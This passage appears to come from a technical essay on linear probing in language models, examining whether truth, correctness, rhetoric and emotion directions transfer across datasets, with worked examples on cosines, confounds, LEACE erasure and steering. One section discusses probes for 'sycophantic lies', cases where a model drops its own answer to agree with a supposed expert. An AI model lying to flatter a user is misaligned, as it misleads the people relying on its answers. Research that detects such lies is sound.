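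A difference of means between right and wrong answers tended to rank wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected. This happened in all eight transfers between maths and films, even though computing the direction used no self-judgement labels. Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. The self-judgement direction transferred above chance from maths to films and from films to maths in every model. The correctness direction did worse than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

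The mixture can change the cosine between datasets even if the model's representations stay the same. Leaving out interactions between the two variables, the difference of means for correctness is

correctness part + (share of right answers endorsed − share of wrong answers endorsed) × self-judgement part

Suppose the correctness parts in two datasets are perpendicular and have length 1, while both datasets share a self-judgement part of length 3. If the model endorses 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones in both datasets, the cosine between their differences of means is 0.76. If it instead endorses 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones in the second dataset, the cosine falls to 0.25. The direction of self-judgement hasn't changed, but it contributes less to the second dataset's difference of means.

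Lu deliberately chose unusual conflict cases. They come from questions that a model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and Lu kept only confident judgements. The results show that a transferable correctness direction can track self-judgement, but they don't show how often this matters in ordinary use.

Rhetorical questions may have a similar problem. If "rhetorical" covers both jokes and questions that structure an argument, a dataset with more jokes will give a different direction from one with fewer. Researchers could label the two kinds separately and compare the joke directions across datasets. If those directions align, the low overall cosine comes from the different mix of kinds in each dataset.

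### A general direction alongside specific ones

The truth study in Llama-3.3-70B suggests that a general truth direction may exist even when probes fail to transfer between domains. Its probes for the basic kinds of truth barely detected sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer to a science or maths question to agree with a supposed expert. In the matching honest examples, the model also agreed with the expert, who preferred the answer the model already believed. Agreement alone therefore could not separate the lies from the honest answers. Yet one probe trained on all the domains together detected truth in each of them, including sycophancy.

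A joint probe can succeed even when the domains don't share a direction. Suppose five domains have perpendicular truth directions, each domain's classes are six standard deviations apart along its own direction, and the noise is equal in every direction. The sum of the five directions has a cosine of only 0.45 with each one, but a probe along that sum still has an AUROC of 0.97 in every domain.

Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than a probe trained for each task. They argue that the sum would have performed badly if the directions overlapped. But directions with a positive cosine reinforce one another, and the sum of seven identical directions points the same way, so the result is compatible with the concept having either one direction or several.

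Testing on a held-out task distinguishes the two accounts better, because a sum of unrelated directions should not work on a new domain. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, AUROC dropped substantially. They also used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination of the six single-task probes, but it did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. These results are stronger evidence for task-specific directions than the low cosines are.

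In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much better transfer. Probes trained on simple factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B generalised to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to question answering. Transfer from ordinary statements to their negations depended on the model. It succeeded on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though success required only an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the difference of means, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network performed about equally well on this test.

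The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement between the two papers. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of the 32-layer Llama model, where the classes were best separated. Azizian and colleagues used the last layer and one 75% of the way through the model, where representations may be more specific to the next output. The tasks also differed between the papers, so a fair comparison would run both sets of tasks at every layer.

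The truth study also tried to isolate the general and specific directions. The researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what remained. The first direction classified truth with an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions and others shared by groups of domains, they trained probes on single domains. Most of these directions worked well on their own domain but performed at about chance on the others.

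This shows that general and specific directions can both be found in the same activations. But the order of removal partly determines which directions count as general or specific, because the general probes come first and can use any shared information. The signal left in a single domain could also come from a quirk of its dataset rather than a special representation of, say, fictional truth.

A second experiment used LEACE, a method that makes a dataset's class means equal so that no linear probe can separate the classes. It erased one kind of truth at a time and trained new probes on the altered activations. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own domains, but some no longer transferred to domains where they had previously worked. This is evidence against a single direction shared by all kinds of truth, since erasing it for one kind would have erased it for the rest.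 The failures to transfer suggest that some directions are shared by several domains but not all.

However, two domains' directions can overlap heavily even when performance after erasure is near-perfect. Suppose the directions are only 10 degrees apart, with equal noise and the classes 30 standard deviations apart. Removing the first domain's direction still leaves the second domain's classes 5.2 standard deviations apart, enough for an AUROC above 0.999. The erasure test can therefore show that two directions are not identical without showing that they are very different.

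Steering tests whether the model uses these directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects were small. On 1,024 factual questions, the specific directions multiplied the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of the wrong answer by about 1.05 on average, and the general direction multiplied it by about 0.93.

The specific directions steered better on this test, but the test was factual and most of those directions came from factual domains. The general direction was also trained on sycophancy data, and steering with the sycophancy direction alone did even more harm. Comparing the specific and general directions on sycophantic lies, and retraining the general direction without sycophancy data, would show whether specific directions steer better across domains or only on data like their own.

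### When a high cosine misleads

Two datasets can also give similar directions because they share a confound. Suppose their concept directions are perpendicular unit vectors, but positive examples are longer texts in both datasets, and this adds the same vector of norm 2, perpendicular to both concept directions. The learned directions are then (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), with a cosine of 0.80. Each will probably classify the other dataset well too, because text length predicts the label in both. Matching the classes for text length would lower the cosine to zero.

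A consistent direction can also represent something other than the intended concept. Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the activation for a question without an answer from the activation for the same question with its correct answer. This difference was far more consistent across questions than the difference between correct and wrong answers. But in three small models, it identified the correct ARC answer only 26 to 35% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. It apparently represented the presence of an answer. Directions like this could align closely across benchmarks while containing little information about correctness.

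Maheswaran and Desarkar found high cosines between emotion directions from different datasets, in contrast to the results for rhetoric and correctness. They computed a direction for each of six emotions from pairs of texts, one expressing that emotion and the other a different one. The texts included tweets, dialogues, descriptions of events and short scenarios written by a language model. In the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, directions from the other datasets were similar to those from the scenarios, especially for happiness and anger. In Gemma's early layers, some pointed in opposite directions.

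The directions were also largely interchangeable. On pairs of tweets, Llama's sadness direction learned from the scenarios identified the sad tweet 79% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the one learned from tweets. Each figure comes from the best layer, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, the results are good evidence that the directions share information that distinguishes emotions across quite different kinds of text.

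What the directions share is less clear. Maheswaran and Desarkar used the same kind of prompt for every dataset, asking the model to infer the emotion. The last token may therefore represent the word the model is about to produce, such as "anger", as well as the emotion in the text. This would fit the stronger agreement in later layers. For happiness, the comparison texts mostly expressed negative emotions, so the happiness direction could largely represent positive sentiment.

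Two controls would help separate these possibilities. Repeating the comparison without an instruction, or asking for arbitrary letters instead of emotion words, would reduce the influence of the upcoming answer. Comparing different emotions across datasets would test whether the agreement is specific to each emotion. If the direction for anger in tweets is as similar to the direction for sadness in dialogues as it is to the direction for anger in dialogues, the directions probably share negative sentiment or some feature of the prompt, and the high cosine is not evidence of a common representation of anger.
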